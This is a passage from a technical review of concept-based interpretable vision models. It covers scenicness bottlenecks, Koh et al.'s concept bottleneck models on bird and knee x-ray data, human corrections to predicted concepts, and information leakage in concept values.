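The index p runs over the 11 × 11 positions of the map, wᵢ is the weight of attribute i, and b is a constant. Raising map i by 1 at position p changes the score by wᵢTᵢ(p), whatever else is in the photograph. A reader can therefore see the whole downstream part in 33 small pictures, one per attribute. "Hiking", "rugged", "ocean" and "ice" raise the score almost everywhere, while "metal", "glass" and "wire" lower it. "Farming" raises it in the bottom half of the image and lowers it in the top third.

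Marcos and colleagues gave the individual attributes no constant term, so that an attribute would affect the score only when the network detected it. This works only if the map of an absent attribute is zero. As they describe the network, however, an attribute's probability can fall below 0.5 only if its map has a negative average. A negative "metal" map multiplied by a negative weight raises the score, so the absence of metal can count as evidence of beauty.

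They trained the upstream part on the attributes first, and then trained both parts together with the loss

L = L_attributes + 0.1 L_scenicness.

The small weight on the second term is meant to stop the network from improving its scenicness scores at the expense of the attributes. The table compares the result with a ResNet-50 that predicts scenicness without attributes, on 30,000 test photographs. RMSE (root mean square error) is the typical size of an error, in points. Kendall's τ measures how well the model ranks the images and ranges from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the right order. Without ties, a τ of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order.

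| Model | RMSE | Kendall's τ | Average precision on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 0.987 | 0.640 | – |
| Attributes, trained jointly | 1.01 | 0.607 | 0.418 |
| Attributes, upstream part frozen | 1.24 | 0.496 | 0.331 |

The bottleneck raised the RMSE by only 2.3% with joint training, but by about 25% when the upstream part was frozen, as in the networks of Losch and colleagues. So keeping the increase small depended largely on letting the scenicness ratings reshape the attribute maps. Marcos and colleagues point out that attribute detection also improved, which suggests that the maps kept their meaning. But the jointly trained network had received more training on the attributes, and they did not compare it with a network that received the same extra training on attributes alone.

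Four people also labelled the attributes in 90 ScenicOrNot photographs, which the researchers used only for testing. The jointly trained model reached an average precision of 0.501, close to the 0.496 average agreement among the annotators. Marcos and colleagues conclude that users can trust the bottleneck on these images. The result shows that the detectors work on photographs from outside their training collection, but matching the annotators is a low standard because they often disagreed.

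### Why a sum is too simple

Some errors were easy to trace. In one photograph, the network mistook a reflection in water for a road, which lowered the score. In another, it mistook a reflection on a lake for ice, which raised the score. A user who compares the maps with the photograph can see whether the score is too high or too low.

In other cases the attributes were reasonable but the score was still wrong. The attributes "metal" and "transport" cannot express the charm of a vintage tram, and the model overrated a landfill because of its rugged, mountain-like shape. The unconstrained network did better on these images. The list of attributes was too short, and the sum was also a limitation because, as Marcos et al. object, it forces each attribute to count independently of the others.

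Suppose people rate a mountain valley 8.0 without a road and 8.5 with one, and a city square 4.0 without a road and 3.0 with one. In a weighted sum, the road has to change both scores by the same amount, so no weight can fit both +0.5 and −1.0. The templates don't solve this, since they depend only on where the road is in the picture. Joint training could work around it by teaching the upstream part to produce a weaker "road" map in mountain scenes. The predicted scores would be more accurate, but the "road" map would no longer represent only roads.

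### From attributes to groups to a score

The 2020 model uses all 102 attributes in SUN Attributes and works in three steps. First, a ResNet-50 produces one map per attribute and averages each map, which gives a list, a, of 102 probabilities. The later steps receive only this list, without the positions that the 2019 model used in its templates, so the shape and arrangement of regions can affect the score only through these probabilities.

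The second step combines the attributes into groups. The activation of group i is a weighted geometric mean,

zᵢ = Πⱼ aⱼ^Gᵢⱼ, with Gᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ = 1.

The weight Gᵢⱼ determines how much group i depends on attribute j. If two attributes have equal weight and both have a probability of 0.9, the activation is 0.9. If one probability drops to 0.1, the activation is √0.09 = 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If it drops to 0, the activation is 0. Marcos et al. call this a "soft-AND", because a group is fully active only if all its attributes are present. The requirement is weak for attributes with small weights, so an attribute with a weight of 0.05 and a probability of 0.1 reduces the activation by only about 11%.

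The constraint on the weights also makes the groups sparse. If a group's weights no longer add up to 1 after a training step, the method moves them to the nearest values that do. It subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative result to zero. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.05 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which removes the third attribute from the group.

In the last step, the model multiplies each activation by a learned score Wᵢ, keeps the K largest contributions in either direction, and adds them to the average rating in the training data:

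y = 4.43 + Σ Wᵢzᵢ, over the K strongest groups.

Marcos et al. first trained the network on the attributes alone. They then froze it and trained 150 groups without scenicness ratings. Random groups would rarely be active, and training cannot easily improve a group that is always near zero. The loss for this stage therefore rewards groups that are active in some images but not all, and that differ from each other. Finally, they trained everything together on both collections, using values of K from 1 to 8 as well as all 150 groups at once, so that a user can choose K afterwards.

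Only nine of the 150 groups ended up with a score of about half a point or more. Marcos et al. list them in a supplement:

| Attributes in the group | Score |
|---|---|
| Climbing, natural, rugged scene | 2.29 |
| Vacationing, climbing, diving, swimming, warm, natural | 1.21 |
| Climbing, rock, ice, snow, natural, rugged scene | 0.86 |
| Climbing, ice, snow, cold | 0.52 |
| Diving, swimming, bathing, waves, ocean | 0.50 |
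| Constructing, wire, metal, rusty, man-made | −0.62 |
| Driving, transporting, asphalt, glossy, matte | −0.84 |
| Shingles, brick, natural light, man-made | −0.98 |
| Metal, natural light, man-made | −2.14 |

In these nine groups, context changes how much an attribute counts. Diving and swimming appear with waves and ocean in a group worth 0.50, and with climbing and natural surroundings in one worth 1.21. But none of the 27 attributes appears in both a positive and a negative group, so context never changes whether an attribute makes a scene more or less beautiful. The model learned hardly any cases like the road example, where the same attribute should raise one score and lower another.

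### A snowy mountain, from image to score

One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a rugged, snowy mountain. People rated it 9.43 on average, the unconstrained network gave it 8.39, and the 2020 model gave it 7.8 with K = 5. The reconstruction below uses the real group scores, but its attribute probabilities are invented to be consistent with the result.

Suppose the network outputs 0.85 for climbing, 0.95 each for natural, rugged and rock, 0.90 for ice, 0.98 for snow and 0.97 for cold, and all attributes within a group have equal weight. The first group's activation is then (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95)^(1/3) = 0.92. The table shows the contributions, assuming the other groups are close to zero.

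| Group | Activation | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, natural, rugged | 0.92 | 2.29 | 2.10 |
| Climbing, rock, ice, snow, natural, rugged | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Climbing, ice, snow, cold | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The contributions add up to 3.38, and 4.43 + 3.38 = 7.81. A person can follow this calculation with a pocket calculator.

The same example shows a weakness of the soft-AND. All three groups include "climbing", so if the network misses it and outputs 0.05, all three activations fall and the score drops to about 6.0, although the mountain and the snow are still there. In a weighted sum, the error would lower the score by at most the weight of "climbing".

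The explanation can also help diagnose wrong scores. The model underrated a picture of a boat because it looked man-made and related to transport. It overrated another picture because of its ruggedness, although the scene contained graffiti, which no attribute covers. Marcos et al. blame the second error on such gaps in the attribute list. But a longer list might not have corrected either score, because the unconstrained network, which needs no list, made similar mistakes. It gave the boat 3.66 and the graffiti scene 6.65, while people gave them 7.17 and 2.11.

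### Fewer attributes, about the same accuracy

On ScenicOrNot, accuracy levelled off at five groups:

| | Unconstrained | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.645 | 0.580 | 0.603 | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| RMSE | 0.940 | 1.111 | 1.037 | 1.018 | 1.019 |

With K = 1, every score must lie between 2.29 and 6.72, because a single group can move the score at most 2.14 below the average or 2.29 above it. With K = 5, the model can produce more extreme scores, but they still tend to be too close to the average.

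Marcos et al. describe the loss of accuracy as comparable to that of the 2019 model. This is true for τ, which fell by 0.036, compared with 0.033 in 2019. But the RMSE was 8.3% higher than the unconstrained network's, compared with 2.3% higher in 2019. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different training and test images, but it does not suggest that groups made the predictions more accurate than a sum did. This fits the finding that no attribute changed sign between the main groups.

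The clear advantage of the groups is shorter explanations. When Marcos et al. removed the smallest contributions from both models, the linear model needed many more attributes to rank the images equally well.

Joint training was again essential, since τ was only 0.468 before it. It barely reduced the average precision of attribute detection, which was 0.601 compared with 0.610 for a network trained on attributes alone. That test used SUN images. Marcos et al. had no ScenicOrNot photographs labelled with all 102 attributes, so they compared maps of the group activations with a land-cover map of Britain. The mountain groups were most active over bare rock, the man-made groups over cities, and the water groups along the coast and in the lake-filled northwest. This suggests that whole groups respond to the right kinds of scene, but it is little evidence about single attributes, such as whether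 "rusty" responds to rust.

They also applied both networks to 1.7 million outdoor photographs from Flickr. Because these photographs have no ratings, Marcos et al. averaged the predictions within the cells of a grid over Britain and compared them with the average ScenicOrNot ratings there. On the coarsest grid, the 2020 model had a lower RMSE than the unconstrained network (0.679 against 0.749) and almost the same τ (0.621 against 0.624). Marcos et al. suggest that the unconstrained network had partly overfitted to ScenicOrNot. Another possible reason is that the 2020 model's predictions are closer to the average. The two collections contain different photographs of each place, and when the target is that noisy, such predictions tend to have smaller errors. They do not improve the ranking, which was slightly better for the unconstrained network on all three grids.

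Neither paper tested the explanations on users. The 90 labelled photographs were used to check whether the attributes were correct, and the argument for readability relies on the small number of groups and on selected examples.

### Linear, sparse or deep

Most concept-based models still use a linear final step, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026). One exception it describes is the neural additive model, which passes each concept through its own small network and adds the results. Such a model can learn that a little water is attractive but a flood is not, and a person can plot each concept's effect as a curve. But it cannot make the effect of a road depend on the mountains around it, whereas the groups in Marcos et al. can.

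A linear final step has a less obvious problem if the layer that produces the concepts is also linear. Let h be the image features, W_c the weights that turn them into concepts, and W_f the weights of the final step. The output is W_f(W_c h) = (W_f W_c)h, which is a single linear function of the features. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that several recent models have this form. Such models stayed above 85% accuracy on a set of 100 object classes even when the researchers replaced the concepts with random strings of letters. The two steps are fully equivalent to an ordinary linear classifier only when there are enough concepts to preserve all the features, but a readable formula can still be accurate for reasons unrelated to the concept names.

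The 2019 model has the same form if its last upstream layer is linear, as in the 2020 model. In that case, only the attribute loss ties the maps to their names. The 2020 model takes a geometric mean between its two linear steps, so they do not merge into one. Tapli and colleagues put their non-linear step before the concepts, which keeps the final formula linear and easy to read.

A simple downstream part also cannot make up for missing concepts. *Concept frustration* (2026) makes this point about linear models in general, which may lose accuracy when the task depends strongly on unnamed concepts. The scenicness models may have such a gap. Sherborne and Malthouse (2025) found that urban photographs with a listed building, one legally protected for its historic value, had scenicness ratings 0.61 points higher on a 10-point scale. The 2020 model has no such concept among its main groups, and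 its group "shingles, brick, natural light, man-made" would lower the score of an old brick house by up to 0.98. *Concept Discovery for The Interpretation of Landscape Scenicness* (Arendsen, Marcos and Tuia, 2020) looked for further concepts among objects, attributes and scene categories from other datasets.

A deep downstream part would not solve this either, because it would receive only the same attributes. Depth helps only when the attributes contain the necessary information and the right way of combining them is complicated. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) tests a compromise, a model that chooses among several functions, each of which can be simple. Using several functions helped when concepts were missing or when their relation to the answer varied between inputs, and black-box functions only occasionally offered the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. However,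 if the choice of function depends on the image and not just on the concepts, it can act as a side channel.

For scenicness, a readable final step reduced accuracy only slightly, and the grouped version made the explanations much shorter. The formula is also easy to check by hand after an edit. But edits do not necessarily improve the answer. On knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that correcting the concepts helped less with a linear downstream part than with a deeper one.

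## Koh et al. 2020: concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues described how to turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model, whereas Bucher, Losch, Marcos and their colleagues each built a readable layer for a particular task. Koh and colleagues used their method to compare different ways of training the same design. They also measured how much a model's answers improve when someone corrects its concept predictions.

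### The recipe and three ways to train it

A developer resizes one layer of an existing network to k units, one per concept. A second loss compares each unit with the label for its concept. In a network that grades knee x-rays using ten concepts, the layer has ten units, and one might learn to output the severity of bone spurs on the inner side of the thighbone. Each training example must include an image x, concept labels c and a target y, but the trained model needs only the image because it predicts the concepts itself.

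Training now involves two losses, one for the concepts and one for the target, and Koh and colleagues compare three ways of combining them. Below, L_C is the error on a single concept, L_Y is the error on the target, i runs over the training images and j over the concepts.

The independent scheme trains the two parts separately:

g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), and f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).

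The downstream part f learns from the true concept labels. It receives predicted values only once the model is in use.

The sequential scheme trains g in the same way, and then trains f on the predictions of g:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

This lets f adapt to g's mistakes. If g often misses bone spurs, for example, f can learn to give them less weight.

The joint scheme trains both parts at once to minimise

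Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)].

In the joint scheme, the task labels also affect g, and λ sets the weight of the concept loss. Suppose a change to g lowers the task loss by 0.05 but raises the concept loss by 0.2. With λ = 1, the total loss rises by 0.15, so training steers g away from the change. With λ = 0.01, the total falls by 0.048, so training pushes g towards it. As λ approaches 0, the joint scheme becomes ordinary training without concepts, and as λ grows without limit, it becomes the sequential scheme.

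### Where the earlier designs fit

The supervised layer of Losch and colleagues is closest to the sequential scheme, because they froze the concept detectors before retraining the later layers. But they trained only a linear layer on the concepts, on top of a network already trained on street scenes, whereas Koh and colleagues fine-tuned the image network itself on the concepts.

The other difference is the source of the labels. Losch and colleagues took their concepts from a separate dataset and had no part or material labels for the street scenes. They therefore could not have used the independent scheme, which trains f on the true concepts of the task's own images, and they could set scores to zero but not correct wrong ones. As an alternative, they mentioned but did not try training a network from scratch with an added concept loss, which is the joint scheme.

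The 2019 scenicness model of Marcos and colleagues had a sequential version, with the upstream part frozen, and a joint version, whose small weight on scenicness corresponds roughly to λ = 10. Among the older systems, the face verifier of Kumar and colleagues was sequential because its final classifier learned from attribute scores. The animal classifier of Lampert and colleagues was closer to independent because people had written its attribute table without reference to the classifiers' mistakes.

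Bucher and colleagues' system fits none of the three schemes. They began training it much like the sequential scheme, continued like the joint one, and dropped the question loss at the end, which is like setting λ to 0 partway through joint training. The bottleneck is also text, so it has no units to match with concepts.

### Labels for birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on two tasks whose images already had concept labels. The first was identifying bird species. The dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with each photograph labelled for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Each of the about 3.7 million labels came from a single online worker who was not a bird expert. The labels were noisy, partly because some attributes are hard to tell apart. For the same species, some workers called the belly red and others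 called it rufous, a reddish brown.

To reduce the noise, the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species.

The vote turns millions of labels into a table of 200 species by 112 attributes, like the one Lampert and colleagues used for 50 animals. A good field guide might have supplied a similar table at a far lower cost. The table also has the same weakness as Lampert's, because a crow counts as having black wings even when its wings are hidden. And if a species has black males and brown females, and most of the pictures show males, the label for a female will be wrong.

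The second task was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays from 4,172 patients on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. The ten concepts describe bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. Radiologists use these features to assign the grade, so the concepts suit the task unusually well. Each x-ray has its own concept values, so two knees with the same grade can have different values.

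These labels are incomplete. Except for joint space narrowing, radiologists recorded the features only for patients who had a grade of at least 2 in one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the researchers filled in zeros, following an earlier study. Most knees with grades 0 and 1 then had the same concept values, so the researchers merged the two grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3. They also removed eight other features that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, because these had too few positive examples to learn from and including them made the predicted grades less accurate.

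### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

f was a single linear layer for birds and a small three-layer network for knees. The joint models used λ = 0.01 for birds and λ = 1 for knees, the values that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. The table gives errors on the test images. For knees, these are root mean square errors, in grades for the target and on a standardised scale for the concepts.

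| Model | Knees: grade | Knees: concepts | Birds: species | Birds: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |
| Multi-task | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

On the x-rays, the sequential and joint bottlenecks did slightly better than the standard network. The multi-task network, which was trained on the same concept labels but had no bottleneck, trailed them by less than the variation between training runs. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the additional labels and not from the bottleneck.

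On the bird task, the bottleneck increased the error by 2.4 points with joint training and by more than 6 points with the other two training schemes. Koh and colleagues describe all three schemes as comparable to standard models overall. This is fair for the x-ray results and the joint bird model, but less so for the other two bird models.

The joint bird model's species accuracy was over 4 percentage points higher than the sequential model's, although its concepts were hardly more accurate. It got about 3.5 of the 112 concepts wrong per bird (3.1%), compared with about 3.8 (3.4%) for the sequential model. This small difference is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Because the task labels helped shape the joint model's concept values, those values may also contain clues to the species beyond the named attributes, which would be a form of leakage.

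The standard network's concept errors in the table come from linear probes. Error rates make the bird probe look better than it is, because most attributes are absent from most species and a model can often be right by answering "absent". The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, does not count correct "absent" answers. It was 0.92 for the bottlenecks and 0.77 for the probe.

On the x-rays, the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.84 for the bottlenecks and 0.72 for the probe. Koh and colleagues also probed a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts, and its error on the knee concepts was about the same as the standard network's. A network designed to encourage interpretable concepts does not necessarily learn the ones radiologists use.

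### When concept labels save training images

The sequential bottleneck graded knees about as well with roughly a quarter of the x-rays as the standard network did with all of them. The bottlenecks brought no such saving on birds, where the standard and joint models were more accurate than the other bottlenecks at every training set size. The x-ray result could matter more to a hospital than the small gain in accuracy, because a radiologist already looking at an x-ray can add a few labels more cheaply than the hospital can collect another x-ray.

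Koh and colleagues sketch an explanation using a simple case in which every relationship is linear. The input has d numbers, k concepts are weighted sums of these plus noise with variance σ_C², and the target is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². The excess error of a model is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of the excess errors satisfies

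excess error of independent bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

Suppose there are 1,000 input numbers and 10 concepts, the target noise is 1 and the concept noise is 0.1. The bound is (0.01 × 1 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) = 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. This is because the standard model must estimate 1,000 weights from the noisy target, while the bottleneck estimates only 10 from it and learns its input weights from the much cleaner concept labels.

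If the concepts are as noisy as the target, the bound rises to 1.01/2, or about 0.51. With a concept noise variance of 10, it is 0.91, and the bottleneck has almost no guaranteed advantage. Adding inputs or removing concepts cannot lower the bound below σ_C²/(σ_Y² + σ_C²), so clean concept labels matter even with very few concepts.

A tenfold reduction in excess error can still be a small improvement overall. The best possible predictor in the first example has an error of 1.1, because the noise is unpredictable. With 11,001 training examples and an input variance of 1, the formulas in the paper's appendix give a total error of 1.21 for the standard model and 1.11 for the bottleneck. That is a reduction of about 8%, and it shrinks with more data.

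The analysis also assumes that the input affects the target only through the concepts, so the bottleneck loses no useful information. This is plausible for a knee grade that radiologists base on the same features, but less so for 200 bird species described by 112 attributes. The standard network's better results on the bird task suggest that the attributes omit some useful information.

A second assumption favours the bottleneck. To simplify the proof, Koh and colleagues train its two parts on separate datasets of n examples each, while the standard model gets only n in total. If each part got n/2 examples instead, the ratio would roughly double, and the bottleneck's advantage would disappear in the equal-noise case. In practice both parts can learn from the same images, but the proof does not cover this.

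### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

A standard network may learn that a certain species usually appears against water and then misidentify it on land. To test for this error, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto other scenes. They gave each species its own type of background in the training images, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds in the test images, so the same species might appear in a coffee shop.

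The standard network got 62.7% of the test birds wrong. The independent and joint bottlenecks each got 48.2% wrong, and the sequential one 49.6%. Koh et al. attribute the difference to the concepts being shared between species. Black wings, for example, occur in many species and so appeared against many backgrounds. A forest path was therefore a poor clue to black wings, although it was a perfect clue to one species.

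The bottleneck models still misclassified nearly half of the birds, and their concept error roughly doubled to about 7%, or around eight wrong attributes per bird. The joint model had been 4.1 points more accurate than the independent one on ordinary photographs, but this lead disappeared. Some of its extra accuracy may have depended on clues that were lost when the backgrounds changed.

The comparison leaves out the multi-task network, which had the same concept labels and did best on ordinary photographs. Without it, one cannot tell whether the bottleneck made the models more robust or training on attributes alone would have been enough. Koh and colleagues also do not expect every set of concepts to help. If the concepts had included "near water", for example, the bottleneck could have passed the misleading background on to f.

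### Correcting the concepts of a finished model

A radiologist using such a model might notice that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the x-ray. She could set that concept to zero and let the model recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the labels stored for the test images.

For the x-rays, Koh et al. corrected each concept on its own in a validation set and ranked the concepts by how much this improved the grades. They then corrected the concepts in the test images, starting with the most useful. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

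That is a large improvement for two values per knee, but some of the stored labels depended on the grade. The researchers had filled in zeros for patients who never had a grade of 2 or more. Replacing a wrong prediction with one of these zeros therefore adds information from the patient's grades, which a radiologist could not get from the x-ray alone. Most of the other concept values came from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that only studies with people could establish it.

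The training scheme also affected how much corrections helped. Without corrections, the independent x-ray model was slightly worse than the other two, but once all ten concepts were correct, it was the best. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true grade equals the bone-spur score, and g outputs only half of the true score. An f trained on these predictions learns to double them, so for a knee with a true score of 1, g outputs 0.5 and f correctly outputs 1. If someone corrects the 0.5 to 1, f doubles it to 2. An f trained on the true scores would output 0.5 before the correction and 1 after it.

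In the joint scheme, a small λ makes the problem worse because it lets the concept values drift further from their labels. When the researchers trained a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its concepts with the true values slightly increased the error. The bird model also used λ = 0.01, but its concepts were accurate, so no single value of λ is safe for every task.

Correcting attributes in the sequential and joint bird models required a further step, because f receives a raw score for each attribute before the model converts it to a probability. Scores of 3 and 6 both mean that the attribute is very likely present (probabilities of 0.95 and 0.998), so no single score is correct. The researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also tried a joint model whose f receives probabilities, which a person can set directly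 to 0 or 1. Corrections worked better in this model, but its error before any correction was higher (22.4% compared with 19.9%).

Koh et al. corrected related attributes together, assuming that a person who sees a black wing would determine all the wing colours at once. Accuracy improved substantially, again most in the independent model, but a large gain required several groups of corrections. They corrected the groups in random order, so many of the corrections probably had little to do with the species in question.

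The bird results are also optimistic because the corrected values came from the species table. For a brown female of a mostly black species, the "correct" wing colour is black, although a person looking at the photograph would say brown. Someone who corrects every visible attribute this way copies the species' row into the model, which almost gives it the answer. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that they assume experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look the same.

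Koh et al. made some allowance for hidden parts, but their paper describes it in two ways. According to the main text, they corrected an attribute only if it was visible in the photograph, whereas according to the appendix, they set hidden attributes to 0. The two are not equivalent, because f had learned from labels in which a crow has black wings whether or not they are visible. Setting hidden wings to "not black" could push the model away from the right species.

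### Corrections that fail or contain mistakes

Later studies repeated these simulations and found that corrections do not always help. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which follows the same protocol, reports that correcting several concepts can raise the error of standard concept bottleneck models. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), the accuracy of jointly trained models dips partway through a series of corrections. Both papers attribute the failures to leakage.

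The mismatch between predicted and corrected values is easier to address. *TRACE* (2026), a model that assesses how a brain tumour is changing over time from 3D scans, randomly replaces some predicted concepts with their true values during training. It also penalises differences between the outputs with and without these replacements. The downstream part thus learns from a mix of the inputs used in the sequential and independent schemes. In the paper's tests, this step contributed more to performance than any other single component.

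Real users will also make mistakes when they correct concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests this on a synthetic task of classifying robots. The table shows the percentage accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck model, by who corrects it and how many concepts they may correct per robot.

| Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 83.9 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.3 |
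| Expert | 83.9 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Language model | 83.9 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 87.5 |

When all concepts could be corrected, the expert's corrections raised accuracy by 6.7 points, half the 13.4-point gain from perfect corrections. Most of the expert's gain came from the first correction. These figures are for one synthetic task, so the gap may be larger or smaller for x-rays, but they suggest that simulations with stored labels can greatly overstate how much a person's corrections would raise accuracy.

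A correction can also have almost no effect. In the same benchmark, a model called ProbCBM replaces each corrected concept with a learned list of numbers for "present" or "absent". The two lists ended up nearly identical, so f received almost the same input whatever the person chose. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also makes deliberately wrong edits, which can reveal this kind of failure. If a wrong edit doesn't make the predictions worse, the model probably depends little on the concept.

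### Two names for the same idea

Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck a "classic idea" and list Bucher and colleagues and Losch and colleagues among the recent systems that had brought it back. In their 2021 article, Losch and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models as the work most closely related to their supervised layers. They say that, unlike their own work, Koh and colleagues tested only image classification and did not look for concepts without labels. The first claim is not quite accurate, since the model predicted the x-ray grade as a number, using regression.

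Semantic bottlenecks are a broader category than concept bottleneck models. A concept bottleneck model, as defined in 2020, has a fixed list of concepts chosen by people and one unit trained to match each concept. The supervised layer of Losch and colleagues has this form at every location in the image. Their unsupervised layer does not, because nobody chooses its concepts beforehand. The text that Bucher and colleagues use as a bottleneck does not have this form either.

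Researchers have never followed this distinction closely. In 2020, Marcos et al. used "semantic bottleneck" for an attribute layer followed by a linear step, which also fits Koh et al.'s definition of a concept bottleneck model from the same year. The newer name has since spread to text, as in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026). A reader who searches for only one of the names will miss closely related work.

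Earlier work had also edited the bottleneck, although Koh and colleagues call the ability to intervene "previously-unexplored". Bucher and colleagues had changed a search for zebras into a search for cows, and Losch and colleagues had deleted the evidence for four classes across a whole validation set. Bucher and colleagues had also replaced all the generated text with human text, which came close to correcting every concept at once.

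Koh and colleagues measured how the error falls as someone corrects one concept after another. The earlier tests could not show how many corrections a user would need, because the zebra edit was a single example, the deletions only removed evidence, and the human text replaced everything in one step. The researchers also repeated the measurement for different training schemes, values of λ and downstream parts. When they replaced the three-layer f in the x-ray model with a linear one, the errors on the grade and the concepts stayed similar, but the model responded quite differently to the same corrections. A developer who wants users to correct a model therefore has to test how it responds to corrections.

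## Whether the concepts carry more than their names say

Suppose a street-scene model outputs a "wheel" score of 0.6 for every bus and 0.9 for every car, perhaps because buses have more bodywork over their wheels. Both scores correctly indicate that a wheel is present. But if the downstream part outputs "car" above 0.75 and "bus" below it, it separates the two classes perfectly using a concept they share. This is called leakage, because the concept values carry task information beyond what the named concepts mean.

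Someone who reads "wheel present" for both vehicles cannot tell why the model's answers differ. If they correct the bus's wheel score from 0.6 to 1, the answer changes to "car", because the correction, though accurate, removes the difference the model was using.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage with mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's value and Y the task label, there is task leakage when

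I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

In a dataset with equal numbers of buses and cars, the true value of "wheel" is always 1, so it gives 0 bits about the class, while the "wheel" score gives 1 bit. A concept score can also carry extra information about another concept, for example if the "wheel" score reveals whether the vehicle has a roof rack.

### Experiments with too few or useless concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in the knee x-ray model of Koh and colleagues by reducing it to one concept at a time. One concept gives much less information about the grade than ten do, so without leakage the error should rise sharply. For comparison, they predicted the grade from the true concept values. The table gives root mean square errors, measured in grades, and the averages over the ten one-concept models are calculated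 from their results.

| Concept values from | One concept: range | One concept: average | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True labels | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a model with one concept did almost as well as a model with ten. The grade is a single number, so one channel can carry all of it, and joint training pushes the part of the network before the concepts to encode it there. The concept loss had the same weight as in the original x-ray model, so an unusually weak concept loss does not explain the result.

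Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that the other two schemes perform about as well as the true labels and that their training does not reward leakage. But the sequential model had a lower error than the true labels gave for nine of the ten concepts, and the same error for the other. The average difference was 0.05, while results varied by less than 0.01 between training runs. So the predicted concepts seem to have been slightly more useful than the true ones, even though the upstream part of the model was never trained on the grades.

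*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* shows more clearly that concept outputs can carry more information than their names say. The researchers removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts are false for every remaining picture. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two outputs. The true concept values would allow 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%.

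Training could only push both outputs towards zero, and how close they came depended on the picture. The output for "is a four" correlated at −0.72 with the weighted sum of pixels that varies most across the pictures. That sum alone could distinguish odd from even digits 86% of the time. The outputs therefore carried information about the digit's shape, which the second network learned to use.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the concepts with meaningless ones. They divided the space of all possible pictures with random planes and labelled each picture by which side of each plane it fell on. The table shows how accurately a network could then tell odd digits from even ones among 0, 1, 6 and 7. "Hard" values are 0 or 1, and "soft" values are the concept network's probabilities.

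| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The 14-point difference in the last row comes from leakage, because the soft values predict the answer better than the concepts do. The 78.3% arises instead because a hundred arbitrary yes-or-no facts about a picture describe it fairly well, even if none of them means anything to a person. High accuracy, even with hard values, is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are sensible.

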